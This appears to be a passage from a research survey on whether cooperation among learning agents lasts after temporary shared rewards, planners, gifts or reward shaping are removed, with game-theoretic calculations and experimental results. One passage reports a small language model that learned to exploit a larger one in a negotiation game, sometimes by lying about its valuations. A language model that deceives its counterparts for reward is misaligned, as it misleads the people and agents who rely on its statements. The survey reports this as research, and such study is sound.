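The result is clearest in Stag Hunt, where players who never had a planner almost always ended in mutual defection, while players who had one for a limited time kept cooperating after it was removed, slightly more often than before. Without a planner, the players' cooperation rates p and q both started at 25%, so p + q was below 1 and further learning led to defection.

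Temporary support helps only if it gets the players to the point where further learning sustains cooperation without it. In one variant, the planner could move reward from one player to the other but couldn't change the total. Mutual cooperation in the Stag Hunt then averaged 69.2% with the planner still on, with a standard deviation of 45.3 percentage points. Seven runs near 99% and three near zero would produce almost exactly these figures. If that is what happened, the three runs would have stayed uncooperative after the planner was switched off, as reliably as the other seven would have kept cooperating.

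In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation collapsed, but in some runs one player seems to have kept cooperating much more than its partner. Their average total reward after switch-off was 2.60. The total in this game is 2 plus twice the sum of the two cooperation rates, so the rates added up to about 0.30 on average. If the players had been equally cooperative within each run, they would have cooperated together in at least 2.25% of rounds, but they did so in only 0.48%.

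The slow start could explain this. Suppose one player begins by cooperating 99.35% of the time and the other 99.5%. In the calculation above, by the time the first player's cooperation has fallen to 10%, the second still cooperates 96% of the time. A tiny difference when shared rewards are removed can therefore let one player exploit the other for a long period.

Chicken has the most puzzling result, with mutual cooperation averaging 53.8% and varying widely between the ten runs. Together with the total reward, this average implies that exactly one player cooperated in 45% of rounds and neither did in about 1%. The balanced outcome, in which each player settles at a cooperation rate of two thirds, fits poorly because both players would then defect in 11% of rounds. More likely, in most runs one player kept cooperating almost all the time while the other was moving towards defection, and the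 runs had reached different points when the experiment stopped.

This is an inference, since the published figures are averages, not individual runs. If it is right, mutual cooperation was still falling when it was measured at 53.8%, and a longer run would probably bring it close to the 3.7% rate among players who never had a planner. The decline should be slower than in the Prisoner's Dilemma because greed is half as large. The result is therefore weak evidence that cooperation partly survives in Chicken.

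The experiment supports the calculation well in the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt, but under unusually simple conditions. When the planner had to estimate payoffs from samples of play, mutual cooperation reached only 61.3% in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 52.2% in Chicken, even with the planner on, though it still reached 96.0% in the Stag Hunt. Baumann and colleagues also trained ten players in a larger Prisoner's Dilemma, where the planner again produced cooperation, but they do not report switching it off.

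In the Stag Hunt, Shcherbinin and colleagues added a correction to each agent's update that accounted for its effect on the other agent's future learning, then later phased the correction out. Phasing it out did not measurably reduce cooperation. Agents reached cooperation from 42.5% of starting points when the correction was phased out and 41.25% when it stayed on, compared with 27.0% under ordinary policy-gradient learning. The payoffs never changed, so this tests the removal of a learning aid, not of a reward.

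### Rare payments are not the same as no payments

Payments can shrink towards zero, as the planner's did, while the incentive to cooperate stays the same. Suppose a planner fines a player f for each defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The advantage of cooperating becomes f − 1. With a fine of 1.5, the player pays less in total as defections become rarer, but the advantage is +0.5 whether the player defects in half of all rounds or in one round out of a thousand.

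The average fine per round, by contrast, is f(1 − p), which shrinks as the player defects less. At p = 0.9935, a fine of 1.5 lowers each player's average reward by about 0.01 per round. Removing the fine changes the advantage of cooperating from +0.5 to −1, so further learning reduces cooperation.

A bonus of 1.5 for each act of cooperation would create the same incentive, but at p = 0.9935 it would require about 150 times as much in payments. Baumann and colleagues point out that rewarding cooperation takes less in payments than punishing defection only while cooperation is the less common action, which is why their planner switched to fines. Its payments over training averaged 0.77 per round in the Prisoner's Dilemma, 0.45 in the Stag Hunt and 0.41 in Chicken. The Stag Hunt was the only game in which the payments could stop without undoing the cooperation. If a designer gradually reduces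 the fine itself, greed returns as soon as it falls below 1.

Support can also become too weak without anybody removing it. In *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026) studied agents that reward or penalise one another while the environment's own rewards change in size. One existing method has agents exchange tokens of a fixed value. According to the paper's analysis, that value must be at least as large as fear and at least a third of greed. In the paper's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, greed and fear are both 1, so a token worth 1 is just enough. Doubling every reward would leave the dilemma unchanged, but the token would have to be worth 2.

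A method in which agents learn how much to pay one another produced high cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with the original payoffs, but it did worse when the payoffs changed scale. The payments never stopped, so this is only indirect evidence about removing shared rewards. It suggests that a designer should compare the size of any remaining incentive with greed and fear, and check again whenever the rewards change.

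### Evidence from deep networks

As of December 2026, no one seems to have published an experiment in which deep networks learned to cooperate under a shared reward in Cleanup, Harvest or a similar game, then continued training on individual reward instead. Several studies come close, but each leaves out an important part of this test.

Baumann (2022), in *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, tested the planner with neural-network agents in the Coin Game. Two agents move around a grid of nine squares, and each earns 1 for any coin it picks up. If the coin has the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2. Five training runs of 250,000 episodes, with the planner active throughout, produced somewhat more cooperation than indiscriminate coin-collecting would. The amount varied widely, and no run reached full cooperation. Baumann does not report switching the planner off, and there would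 have been little stable cooperation for further learning to end.

In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, training went in the opposite direction, from self-interest to shared rewards. After the first stage of training in Cleanup, agents left the river as soon as apples appeared and returned only when pollution had stopped the apples from growing. After further training with shared rewards, one agent cleaned full time, ate no apples and depended entirely on its share of what the others gathered. The study did not test whether this agent would leave the river if the sharing stopped.

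Language models offer another partial test, because many cooperate before any training on a social dilemma. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained several open models on individual reward by having copies play each other. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, every model at first earned more reward than constant defection would, then drifted towards defection. In two games about dividing items, Qwen models briefly did better than greedy play before they turned greedy too, while Llama and Gemma models started with low rewards and went straight to greedy strategies.

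The drift is more surprising in a repeated game than it would be in a single round. Suppose a partner cooperates until the first defection and then defects forever, and the game continues after each round with probability δ. Cooperating throughout earns R/(1 − δ). Defecting now earns T once and P in every later round, or T + δP/(1 − δ) in total. Cooperation is at least as good when

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

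With the payoffs used here, the threshold is one third. Mutual cooperation can therefore be an equilibrium of the repeated game even though it isn't one in a single round. But this equilibrium depends on partners responding to defection, which agents that learned to cooperate under a shared reward may never have needed to do.

Piche and colleagues found that unconditional cooperation can leave a model open to exploitation. They trained a small model on its own reward against a fixed copy of a larger one, GPT-OSS-120B, in a game where players exchange messages before dividing coins. After about 50 training steps, the small model began to exploit the larger one, sometimes by lying about which player valued the coins more. When the fixed opponent was a model that had learned to punish greed, the learner ended up cooperating. Both learners followed their individual reward, and the partner's response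 determined whether cooperating earned more reward.

Piche and colleagues also trained models on the sum of both players' rewards in the coin game. These models earned 49.9 per round with one another, compared with 27.5 for models trained on individual reward. They would have been ideal for testing what happens when a shared reward is removed, but the researchers used them only as fixed opponents. The drift in the other models is good evidence that starting out cooperative does little to keep a model cooperative as training continues. It can't show whether cooperation learned from a shared reward would last longer than the cooperation a language model starts with.

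### When the learning algorithm itself causes the loss

The closest experiment with small neural networks separates the effect of the game from the effect of the training method. In *After Cooperation Is Learned*, Hao, Yue and colleagues (2026) took networks that already cooperated, trained them further on the environment's rewards, and recorded how long the cooperation lasted. They counted it as lost after five consecutive failed evaluations.

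One of the two games was a small version of Cleanup, with two agents on a grid of 20 squares. The networks learned to cooperate by imitating a scripted teacher, and they passed 99.4% of test episodes before further training. The other game, MinEx, is a repeated exchange between two producers, each better at making one of two goods. Each can be self-sufficient, or specialise and trade. The researchers chose settings in which the threat of ending the exchange makes continued trade worthwhile, so cooperation can be an equilibrium.

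Hao and colleagues compared two ways of turning gradients into updates. Plain gradient descent takes a step proportional to the gradient. Adam, a widely used alternative, rescales each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients. The researchers also varied the critic, a part of the network that predicts future reward to help the policy learn. In one version, the critic's errors could change the layers it shared with the policy. A second version blocked those changes, and a third had no critic. The table gives the share of runs that lost cooperation when the rewards had their normal size.

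| Game and update method | Critic can change shared layers | Critic's changes blocked | No critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Cleanup, plain gradient descent | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Small Cleanup, Adam | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| MinEx, plain gradient descent | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| MinEx, Adam | 50% | 3% | 0% |

In the small Cleanup, cooperation survived completely with plain gradient descent and failed completely with Adam, although the game and starting policy were the same. The slow start described above may be part of the reason. Plain gradient descent takes tiny steps when a policy is nearly certain, whereas Adam largely cancels this effect by scaling up small gradients. In the one-parameter Prisoner's Dilemma, if θ moved by about η at every step, the probability of cooperating would fall from 0.9935 to one half in about 5/η steps instead of 162/η. If so, the 200-update test was too short for the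 runs with plain gradient descent to fail. Hao and colleagues did not test this explanation, and they caution that cooperation that lasts until the end of a run may not be stable afterward.

The MinEx results show that agents can lose cooperation even when the game has an equilibrium that sustains it. With Adam and a critic that could alter the shared layers, this happened in 30 of 60 runs. Multiplying every reward by four raised the number to 60, and dividing by four reduced it to two, although neither change affects the equilibria. A stronger incentive to cooperate did not protect the agents either. Across all reward sizes, the setting with the widest margin in favour of cooperation lost it in 60 of 100 runs, and the setting with the narrowest lost it in 45.

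The networks had never received a shared reward, so these results concern continued learning rather than the removal of that reward. Both agents in each game used the same network parameters, which makes it harder for one to start defecting while the other continues to cooperate. The test for cooperation in the small Cleanup relied on total reward, pollution and the number of apples collected. A group can fail this test because its members have learned to leave the cleaning to each other, or because the updates have damaged their ability to clean and gather.

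## Can temporary rewards select an outcome that lasts?

Mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium in a Stag Hunt, so temporary rewards only have to get the agents there. This is why cooperation in that game continued after Baumann and colleagues removed their planner. But their Stag Hunt was fairly easy. In riskier versions, learners without added rewards nearly always end at the worse equilibrium, so temporary rewards have to change their behavior more.

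### Why learners miss the better equilibrium

Wang, Beliaev and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting*, study two players who choose between hunting a stag and foraging for mushrooms. Hunting together pays each player 2. Foraging pays 1 whatever the partner does. Hunting alone pays r, which is negative because the stag injures a lone hunter. If the partner hunts with probability q, hunting pays 2q + r(1 − q) on average. This is more than 1 when

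q > (1 − r)/(2 − r)

The researchers use r = −2, −6 and −10 for low, medium and high risk. At medium risk, hunting is better only if the partner hunts more than seven-eighths of the time.

Joint hunting is the payoff-dominant equilibrium, because both players earn more there than when both forage. Joint foraging is the risk-dominant one. An equilibrium is risk-dominant if the product of the two players' losses from switching alone is larger than at the other equilibrium. A player who switches from joint hunting loses 1, so the product is 1. A player who switches from joint foraging loses 1 − r, so the product is 9, 49 or 121. Because the game is symmetric, foraging also has the higher expected payoff for a player who thinks the partner equally likely to hunt or forage. In the planner's Stag Hunt both products were 1, so neither equilibrium was risk-dominant.

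Risk dominance affects the basins of attraction, the sets of starting policies from which learning ends at each equilibrium. Two gradient learners that adjust their probabilities of hunting directly end up hunting if their starting probabilities sum to more than twice the threshold, and foraging if they sum to less. The third column of the table gives the share of all possible starting pairs that end up hunting. The last column gives the share of 1,024 training runs in which Wang and colleagues' agents learned to hunt together. Those agents were deep Q-networks, neural networks that estimate the value of each action.

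| Reward for hunting alone | Partner must hunt more often than | Starting pairs that lead to hunting, simple gradient learners | Runs that reached joint hunting, deep Q-networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 3/4 | 12.5% | 25.4% |
| −6 | 7/8 | 3.1% | 8.6% |
| −10 | 11/12 | 1.4% | 0.0% |

Both kinds of learner miss the better equilibrium more often as the risk rises, though their exact rates differ. Tang, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization*, found the same with PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm. In their Stag Hunt games, a lone hunter lost between 5 and 100. PPO rarely learned to hunt the stag, and did so less often as the loss grew.

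Exploration probably explains much of the pattern in the last column. At the start of training, each agent chose at random 30% of the time, so even one that preferred hunting hunted in only about 85% of rounds. That was often enough to make hunting worthwhile for its partner at low risk, but not at medium or high risk. The exploration rate had to fall below 25% at medium risk, and below about 17% at high risk, before hunting could yield more reward than foraging, and by then most agents had presumably learned to forage. For the same reason, if a designer restarts training with a high exploration rate after support ends, agents that had learned to hunt may stop, even though joint hunting is an equilibrium.

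The choice of algorithm also affects which outcome agents reach. *Governing Strategic Dynamics* (2025) reports a Stag Hunt with a threshold of one half in which three algorithms reached joint hunting in all 30 runs, while the others did not reach it consistently. In *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026), strongly risk-averse learners settled on the safe choice and earned a team return of about 20, while less risk-averse learners hunted the stag and earned about 60. When the researchers perturbed the partner's behaviour, the stag hunters lost much of their return and the risk-averse agents lost little. An equilibrium with a small basin is hard to reach, and small disturbances can also push agents out of it.

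### Sharing rewards enlarges the basin

Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, studied prosocial agents, which maximise (1 − α) times their own reward plus α times their partner's. An agent with α = 0 is selfish. At α = 0.5 it weighs both rewards equally, which for two players is the same as team reward. They prove that the basin of attraction for joint hunting grows as either player's α rises.

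In the low-risk game of Wang and colleagues, if players weight their own and their partner's rewards equally, a lone hunter and a partner who doesn't hunt both receive the average of −2 and 1, which is −0.5. Hunting is then the better choice when the partner hunts more than 3/8 of the time, instead of 3/4. Equal weighting halves this threshold for every value of r. For the simple gradient learners above, the share of starting pairs that lead to hunting rises from 12.5% to 38% if one player is prosocial and to 72% if both are.

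When the designer removes the sharing, the threshold returns to 3/4, so the outcome depends on when this happens. If both players hunt 60% of the time at that point, they will drift back to foraging, although continued sharing would have led them to full cooperation. If both hunt 80% of the time, they will go on to full cooperation on their individual rewards alone.

Peysakhovich and Lerer never removed the prosocial rewards, so their experiments show only how well such rewards help agents find cooperation. In the two-player matrix game, one prosocial agent helped almost as much as two, a stronger effect than the calculation above implies. The results were weaker in larger groups. When five agents each played with all the others, a single prosocial agent had little influence, but when four of them were connected only to a central fifth, making the central agent prosocial greatly raised the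 chance that everybody hunted. In a "weak-link" game, where five players each chose an effort level and the lowest determined everyone's benefit, the players coordinated poorly on the best outcome even when all five were prosocial.

They also tested neural networks in games of many steps. In one, two agents on a small grid could collect plants safely or try to catch a stag that chased whichever agent was closer. A single prosocial agent helped little, because the agent being chased usually ran into the stag alone and learned to avoid it. In another, called Harvest (not the apple game of the same name), plants were worth more to both players if neither picked them early. One prosocial agent did help there, because random play often left plants to ripen and its partner could easily learn to wait. So the size of a basin depends partly on what agents try early in training, as well as on the payoffs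 at the two equilibria.

### A direct test in Agar.io

Tang and colleagues ran the experiment that is missing for Cleanup and Harvest, but in a game that resembles a Stag Hunt. They trained deep networks on a shared reward and then continued training on individual reward. The game was a simplified version of Agar.io, an online game in which players control cells that grow by eating smaller ones. Two learning agents hunted small scripted cells that were too fast for one agent to catch easily. Together they could surround a cell, but they had to stay close to each other, which let the larger agent eat the smaller one for a big immediate gain.

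With individual rewards from the start, agents first learned to hunt and sometimes cooperated. Then one would happen to eat the other, the reward made such attacks more frequent, and the agents ended up keeping apart. To avoid this, Tang and colleagues trained agents under several altered reward functions, chose the pair that did best in the original game, and trained it further on the original rewards. In the standard version of the game, the chosen pair had trained on a fully shared reward, and only the sharing changed when further training began.

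| Training | Cooperative catches | Attacks on the partner | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual reward throughout | 0.48 | 0.29 | 1.08 |
| Shared reward only | 2.20 | 0.53 | 3.84 |
| Shared reward, then individual reward | 2.03 | 0.55 | 4.34 |

These are averages per episode over three runs. After reward sharing ended, cooperative catches fell slightly, by less than the variation between runs, and attacks hardly changed. The agents hunted alone somewhat more often, which raised their reward. This is good evidence that cooperation learned by deep networks can survive the removal of a shared reward.

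However, further training lasted only 17 million steps, compared with 40 million under the altered rewards, and an accidental attack could still start the same decline later. Tang and colleagues call the outcome an approximate equilibrium based on their experiments, but they do not prove it. Pairs could also learn to cooperate without the shared reward, since the best of several pairs trained on individual reward averaged 1.94 cooperative catches.

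Before the agents resumed learning, Tang and colleagues retrained only the critic for 3 million steps, with the policies fixed. This may have mattered a great deal, because a critic that has learned to predict shared rewards will be wrong about individual ones, and its errors can distort the first updates. Hao and colleagues found that a critic's changes to shared layers could destroy cooperation in the exchange game, which suggests that this precaution is worthwhile.

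Shared reward didn't always lead to frequent cooperative catches. In a second version of the game, an agent lost no reward when its partner ate part of it. Under a shared reward, the smaller agent learned to wait in a corner and be eaten, and the pair made only 0.03 cooperative catches per episode. Tang and colleagues got better results by keeping rewards individual and temporarily removing the reward for eating the partner, which took away the incentive to attack. Cooperative catches reached 1.60 per episode, compared with 0.03 for agents trained on the original rewards throughout. After the researchers restored the reward for eating the partner and trained the agents further, cooperative catches rose to 2.04. Attacks also became more frequent, but they were mostly part of an exchange in which the agents took turns giving up mass to each other.

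### Gifts that disappear by themselves

The support in Agar.io ended because the researchers changed the rewards. Wang and colleagues studied zero-sum gifting, a kind of support that agents abandon on their own. Each player chooses how much reward to give away along with its usual action. The other players split the gift equally, so the group's total reward stays the same. In most of the experiments, a player could give either 0 or 10.

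Giving a gift is strictly dominated, meaning that another action earns more whatever the others do. In a single round, a gift can't affect what the others have already chosen, so a player that hunts and gives 10 earns exactly 10 less than if it had hunted and given nothing. Therefore, no equilibrium in which players choose without randomising includes a gift, and allowing gifts neither adds nor removes equilibria of this kind. The Stag Hunt still has two, both players hunting and both foraging, without gifts in either. In one run that started with frequent gifts, the agents gave less and less as they learned and ended up hunting together without giving anything.

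Although gifts disappear, they can change which equilibrium the agents reach. At high risk, they raised the share of runs that ended in joint hunting from 0.0% to 19.0%, and at medium risk from 8.6% to 21.4%. At low risk, the share fell from 25.4% to 22.0%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Larger groups benefited less. At medium risk, the share rose from 7.8% to 12.1% with three players and from 5.1% to 7.4% with four. Most runs with gifts still ended at the worse equilibrium.

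Wang and colleagues attribute the improvement to gifts reducing the risk of hunting, but this can't be the whole explanation in a one-round game. Under their formula, a player receives a gift whether it hunts or forages, so gifts don't change which action has the higher payoff, and the threshold at medium risk is still 7/8. For gradient learners, the giver's loss may matter more. Because that loss is large, learning quickly shifts probability away from giving, and whichever action without a gift is already more likely gains probability fastest. A player that starts out inclined to hunt may therefore learn to hunt consistently before losses from hunting alone push it towards foraging. This would fit the finding that larger gifts helped more, but the researchers did not test it.

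The disappearance of gifts is a better sign of a lasting outcome than the planner's shrinking payments in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the threat of a fine remained. A gift in a one-round game cannot serve as a promise or a threat, so once agents stop giving, there is no incentive left to remove. The researchers kept the option to give throughout training, but removing it should make no difference to agents that never use it.

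Repeated games are different because a player can respond to earlier gifts. One player might hunt only as long as the other keeps giving. This can be an equilibrium, and the cooperation would end when the gifts do. Wang and colleagues ran a ten-round version in which gifts raised the share of runs with the best outcome from 0.0% to 19.7%, but they call these results preliminary and do not report what happens when gifts become impossible. In a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual defection would remain the only equilibrium even with gifts, but this does not settle whether gifts help in grid-world dilemmas.

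### What cooperation costs when somebody pays for it

An outside party can also influence which equilibrium players choose by promising payments. *K-Implementation* (Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2011) works out how much such promises cost. The payer can't change the rules or fine anyone, but everybody trusts it to pay what it has promised. The only assumption about the players is that they avoid dominated actions. An outcome has a k-implementation if the payer's promises can make it the only one consistent with that assumption, while the payer actually pays at most k in total.

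In a finite game, the lowest price of an outcome is the sum, over all players, of the most that each could gain by deviating from it alone. For mutual cooperation in a two-player dilemma, this is twice the greed, or zero if greed is negative. With the payoffs used by Baumann and colleagues, the price of mutual cooperation per round is 2 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, 1 in Chicken and 0 in the Stag Hunt. An outcome has a price of zero exactly when it is an equilibrium.

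The price can be zero even when the payer offers a reward. In Wang and colleagues' medium-risk game, the payer could promise 7 to anyone who hunts alone. A lone hunter would then earn 1, the same as a forager, so hunting would never be worse than foraging and would be better whenever the partner hunts. If both players hunt, the payer owes nothing. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, by contrast, a payer that can't impose fines must keep paying in every round.

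Learning agents may take dominated actions for a long time before they discover that other actions yield more reward. In *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium*, Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2026) assume that players are no-regret learners, rather than that they avoid dominated actions. A player's regret after T rounds is the total reward it would have received from the best single strategy, chosen in hindsight, minus the total it did receive. A no-regret learner's average regret per round falls to zero as T grows. For many standard algorithms, total regret grows no faster than the square root of T.

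Zhang and colleagues' mediator watches the players and rewards them for moving towards a chosen equilibrium in which nobody randomises. Their scheme for normal-form games, in which all players choose once and simultaneously in each round, scales the game's payoffs to lie between 0 and 1. A player that takes the target action receives a small bonus α and, again as insurance, a further 1 if any other player departed from the target. This makes the target action better than any other by at least α, whatever the others do.

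Each departure from the target therefore adds at least α to a player's regret. If total regret is about √T, a player can depart in at most about √T/α rounds, a fraction T^(−1/2)/α of the total. Leaving aside constants and the number of players, the average payment is at most

α + T^(−1/2)/α

The first term is the bonus and the second is the insurance. Setting α = T^(−1/4) makes both terms equal to T^(−1/4), so the average payment and the average distance from the target shrink together as T grows. Payments average about 0.1 per round over 10,000 rounds and about 0.01 over 100 million. But because the mediator never stops paying, the total rises from about 1,000 to about a million.

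No scheme can avoid this growth for every no-regret learner. Zhang and colleagues prove this with a game that has a good equilibrium and a bad one, and a mediator with a fixed total budget B. They construct players that return to the bad equilibrium whenever it remains an equilibrium under the current payments. Otherwise, the players choose actions for which the mediator must pay more than one half, which can happen fewer than 2B times before the budget runs out. The players then stay at the bad equilibrium forever and incur no regret there, since neither could do better by changing alone.

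This theorem is consistent with the Stag Hunt experiment, in which gradient learners kept cooperating after a limited period of payments, because the two results concern different sets of learners. The theorem rules out a fixed budget that works for every no-regret learner over every length of time, and the players in its proof can jump together from one equilibrium to another. A simple gradient learner can't do this because its next policy depends on its current policy and the rewards. Once both players are inside the basin of joint hunting, each update takes them further in. For such learners, a finite subsidy is enough if it lasts until they are inside the basin and nothing later pushes them out.

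*Learning to Steer Markovian Agents under Model Uncertainty* (Huang, Thoma and colleagues, 2024) studies learners of this second kind, whose updates depend only on the current policy and rewards. A mediator steered two such learners over 500 updates in a Stag Hunt where hunting gives the higher reward if the partner hunts more than two thirds of the time. The mediator did not know whether the players learned quickly or slowly. A payment plan designed for slow learners brought them within 0.01 of the best outcome in 99% of runs, at an average total cost of 10.6. A plan designed for fast learners cost only 5.6 when the players were fast, but it brought slow learners that close in only 13% of runs. A plan that adjusted to the players' observed behaviour succeeded in 87% of runs with slow learners and 99% with fast ones.

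Huang and colleagues do not report any training after the payments stopped. The pairs that came within 0.01 of the best outcome would probably have kept hunting, since both players were far above the two-thirds threshold. Some pairs that missed this target may also have been inside the basin. A designer who only needs cooperation to last could therefore stop paying before the players get that close to the best outcome, but would need a good estimate of where the basin begins.

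Deep networks fit neither description exactly. Their optimisers and stored experience carry information from earlier rounds, so the next update depends on more than the current policy, but ordinary training doesn't make them wait for a budget to run out. The gradient description probably fits them better, and the Agar.io result is consistent with it. The impossibility theorem matters more when a designer knows little about how the other agents learn.

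Steering is also harder in games with several moves. Zhang and colleagues prove that no fixed limit on the payment per round is enough for all games if the mediator sees only the moves players make, and not what they would have done in other situations. Some situations where insurance is needed arise so rarely that the promised payment must be very large to influence anybody. Their scheme therefore lets the largest payment grow with the number of rounds, T, and the average payment falls only as T^(−1/8). In most of the games they tried, however, a limit of 8 or less was enough to bring a standard no-regret algorithm exactly to the target in a finite number of rounds.

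## Which reward shaping can be removed without changing what is stable?

Potential-based shaping is an added reward that leaves the game's equilibria unchanged even while agents receive it. Removing it therefore can't make a stable outcome unstable, although the shaping may already have determined which stable outcome the agents reached. The payments that led players to hunt stags together did change the game while they lasted, but cooperation continued after they ended because joint hunting was already an equilibrium of the original game.

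### A bonus that agents pay back

The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which is higher for states that look promising. An agent that moves from state s to state s′ receives, on top of its usual reward,

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor the agent applies to later rewards. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proposed this formula for single agents.

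Suppose γ is 0.9 and the designer of a game like Cleanup gives a clean river a potential of 10 and a dirty one a potential of 0. When the river becomes clean, the agent receives 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9. The agent then loses 1 for every further step the river stays clean, because 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1. If the river becomes dirty again, the agent loses 10. Starting from a dirty river, the discounted total of these shaping rewards is zero whether the river stays clean forever, gets dirty again after a while or never becomes clean.

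The same cancellation happens with any potential. Over T steps, the discounted shaping rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel. If the game goes on forever and the potential is bounded, the term γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to zero. If the game ends, the designer has to set the potential of final states to zero, or an agent could keep part of the bonus by ending the episode in a state with high potential. In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) lists both conditions and notes that a learned potential does not automatically meet the second.

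The shaping terms add up to −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the game started. Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, used this to extend the result to several agents. They compare the policies one agent could follow while the other agents' policies stay fixed. Shaping lowers the return of every policy by Φ(s₀), so the best policies remain the best. This is true for each agent, so the Nash equilibria stay the same no matter how many agents receive shaping.

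Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2011) also proved a converse in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*. If a shaping reward depends on the states before and after a move but does not have the potential form, it changes the equilibria of at least one game. Their example has two routes to the same state, one direct and one with a stop on the way. If the environment's reward is 1 higher on the direct route and the shaping reward is 2 higher on the indirect route, the agent prefers the direct route without shaping and the indirect route with it. The theorem still allows such shaping to leave the equilibria of other games unchanged.

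### Shaping as a set of starting values

For an agent that learns with a Q-table, a list of value estimates with one entry for each state and action, potential-based shaping has the same effect as different starting values. Wiewiora (2011), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, a note first published in 2003, proved this for single agents. The proof comes down to rearranging the error that Q-learning corrects at each step:

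r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) = r + γ max [Q(s′, a′) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)]

The left side is the error of an agent that receives shaping, and the right side is the error of an agent that receives none but whose table has Φ(s) added to every entry for state s. If the second agent starts with those entries, both agents make the same correction at every update. The added amount is the same for every action in a state, so the two agents also act alike, as long as they choose actions by comparing values within a state.

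Devlin and Kudenko showed that potential-based shaping is still equivalent to changing the initial Q-values when several Q-learners share an environment, because an agent that acts the same way gives its partners the same experiences. A single agent that explores enough should eventually find the best policy from any initial values, but a group may settle on a different equilibrium if its initial values change.

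Devlin and Kudenko demonstrated this with a small coordination game. The first agent chooses between a safe branch, which gives a reward of 9, and a risky branch. On the risky branch, both agents pick one of two actions and receive 10 if they match or −10 if they don't. Taking the safe branch is an equilibrium, as is matching on either action. If the agents mismatch, the first agent could do better by switching to the safe branch, so mismatching is not an equilibrium. Devlin and Kudenko ran the Q-learners for 100,000 episodes and repeated the experiment 100 times.

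| Added reward | Where the agents ended up |
|---|---|
| None | matching 72% of the time |
| Potential highest after a match | matching 100% of the time |
| Potential highest after a mismatch | the safe branch; never matching |
| Bonuses without the potential form | mismatching |

The misleading potential rewarded the agents for reaching a mismatch but subtracted that reward at the next step, so it could not make mismatching stable. It did keep them from discovering that they could match. They settled on the safe branch after about 10,000 episodes, while agents without shaping took 29,000 to settle. The bonuses in the last row included 30 for reaching a mismatch, which was never subtracted. Mismatching therefore gave a net reward of 20 at that step and matching only 10, so the bonuses created a new equilibrium.

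This experiment tests which equilibrium agents reach, not what happens when shaping ends, but the theory predicts that the effect of ending it would depend on what the agents had learned. Agents that mismatch for the bonus would lose 10 each time once it stopped, so they would have reason to change. Agents on the safe branch would have no reason to leave it, because neither can gain by changing its policy alone. Both the harm from a bad potential and the benefit of a good one can therefore outlast the shaping.

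### Why a team reward is different

A team reward also adds the other agents' rewards to an agent's own. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) uses the Prisoner's Dilemma to distinguish this from potential-based shaping. With the payoffs used so far, if each player receives either the sum or the average of both players' rewards, each does better by cooperating whatever the partner does, so mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium.

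The sum adds the partner's payoff to the player's own. The partner's payoff is 3 if the player cooperates and 0 if it doesn't, plus 1 if the partner defects. Whatever the partner does, defecting raises the player's own payoff by 1 and lowers the partner's by 3, so it reduces the sum by 2.

Potential-based shaping cannot change what is stable. In a single-round game, which has a starting state and then ends, it adds −Φ(s₀) to each player's reward whatever they choose. In a repeated game, the state can include what happened in the last round, so a potential could add 3 to a player's reward for cooperating. But it would then subtract 3/γ in the next round, which is worth exactly 3 after discounting and cancels the bonus.

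When the team reward ends, the old payoffs return and mutual defection is again the only equilibrium of the single-round game. Garrido-Merchán accepts that changing the game with a team reward may be the right engineering decision, but argues that designers should report it as a change to the problem, not as a faster way of solving it. A team that learns quickly under a shared reward may have learned the solution to a different game from the one it faces after the reward is removed.

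A designer can test whether an added reward changes an agent's incentives by comparing the reward's discounted total along different courses of play from the same starting state. If the agent's actions can change that total, the reward changes its incentives. The penalty that Hughes and colleagues imposed on agents that earned more than others does this, since an agent can avoid it by earning less. Cooperation learned under such a reward may still last after the reward is removed, as it did in the Stag Hunt, depending on the original game.

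The word "potential" has another meaning in game theory. In an ordinal potential game, a single function of everyone's actions rises whenever one player changes its action to its own advantage. *A potentialization algorithm for games with applications to multi-agent learning* (2026) replaces a game's rewards with ones that approximate such a game, which makes learning faster but can lower the agents' average reward. It proposes training with the new rewards first, then restoring the original ones. These temporary rewards change the game, so an equilibrium reached in the first phase need not exist in the second. The method is also unlikely to help in the Prisoner's Dilemma, which is already an ordinal potential game because the number of defectors rises whenever a player changes its action to its own advantage.

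### Pavlov in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma

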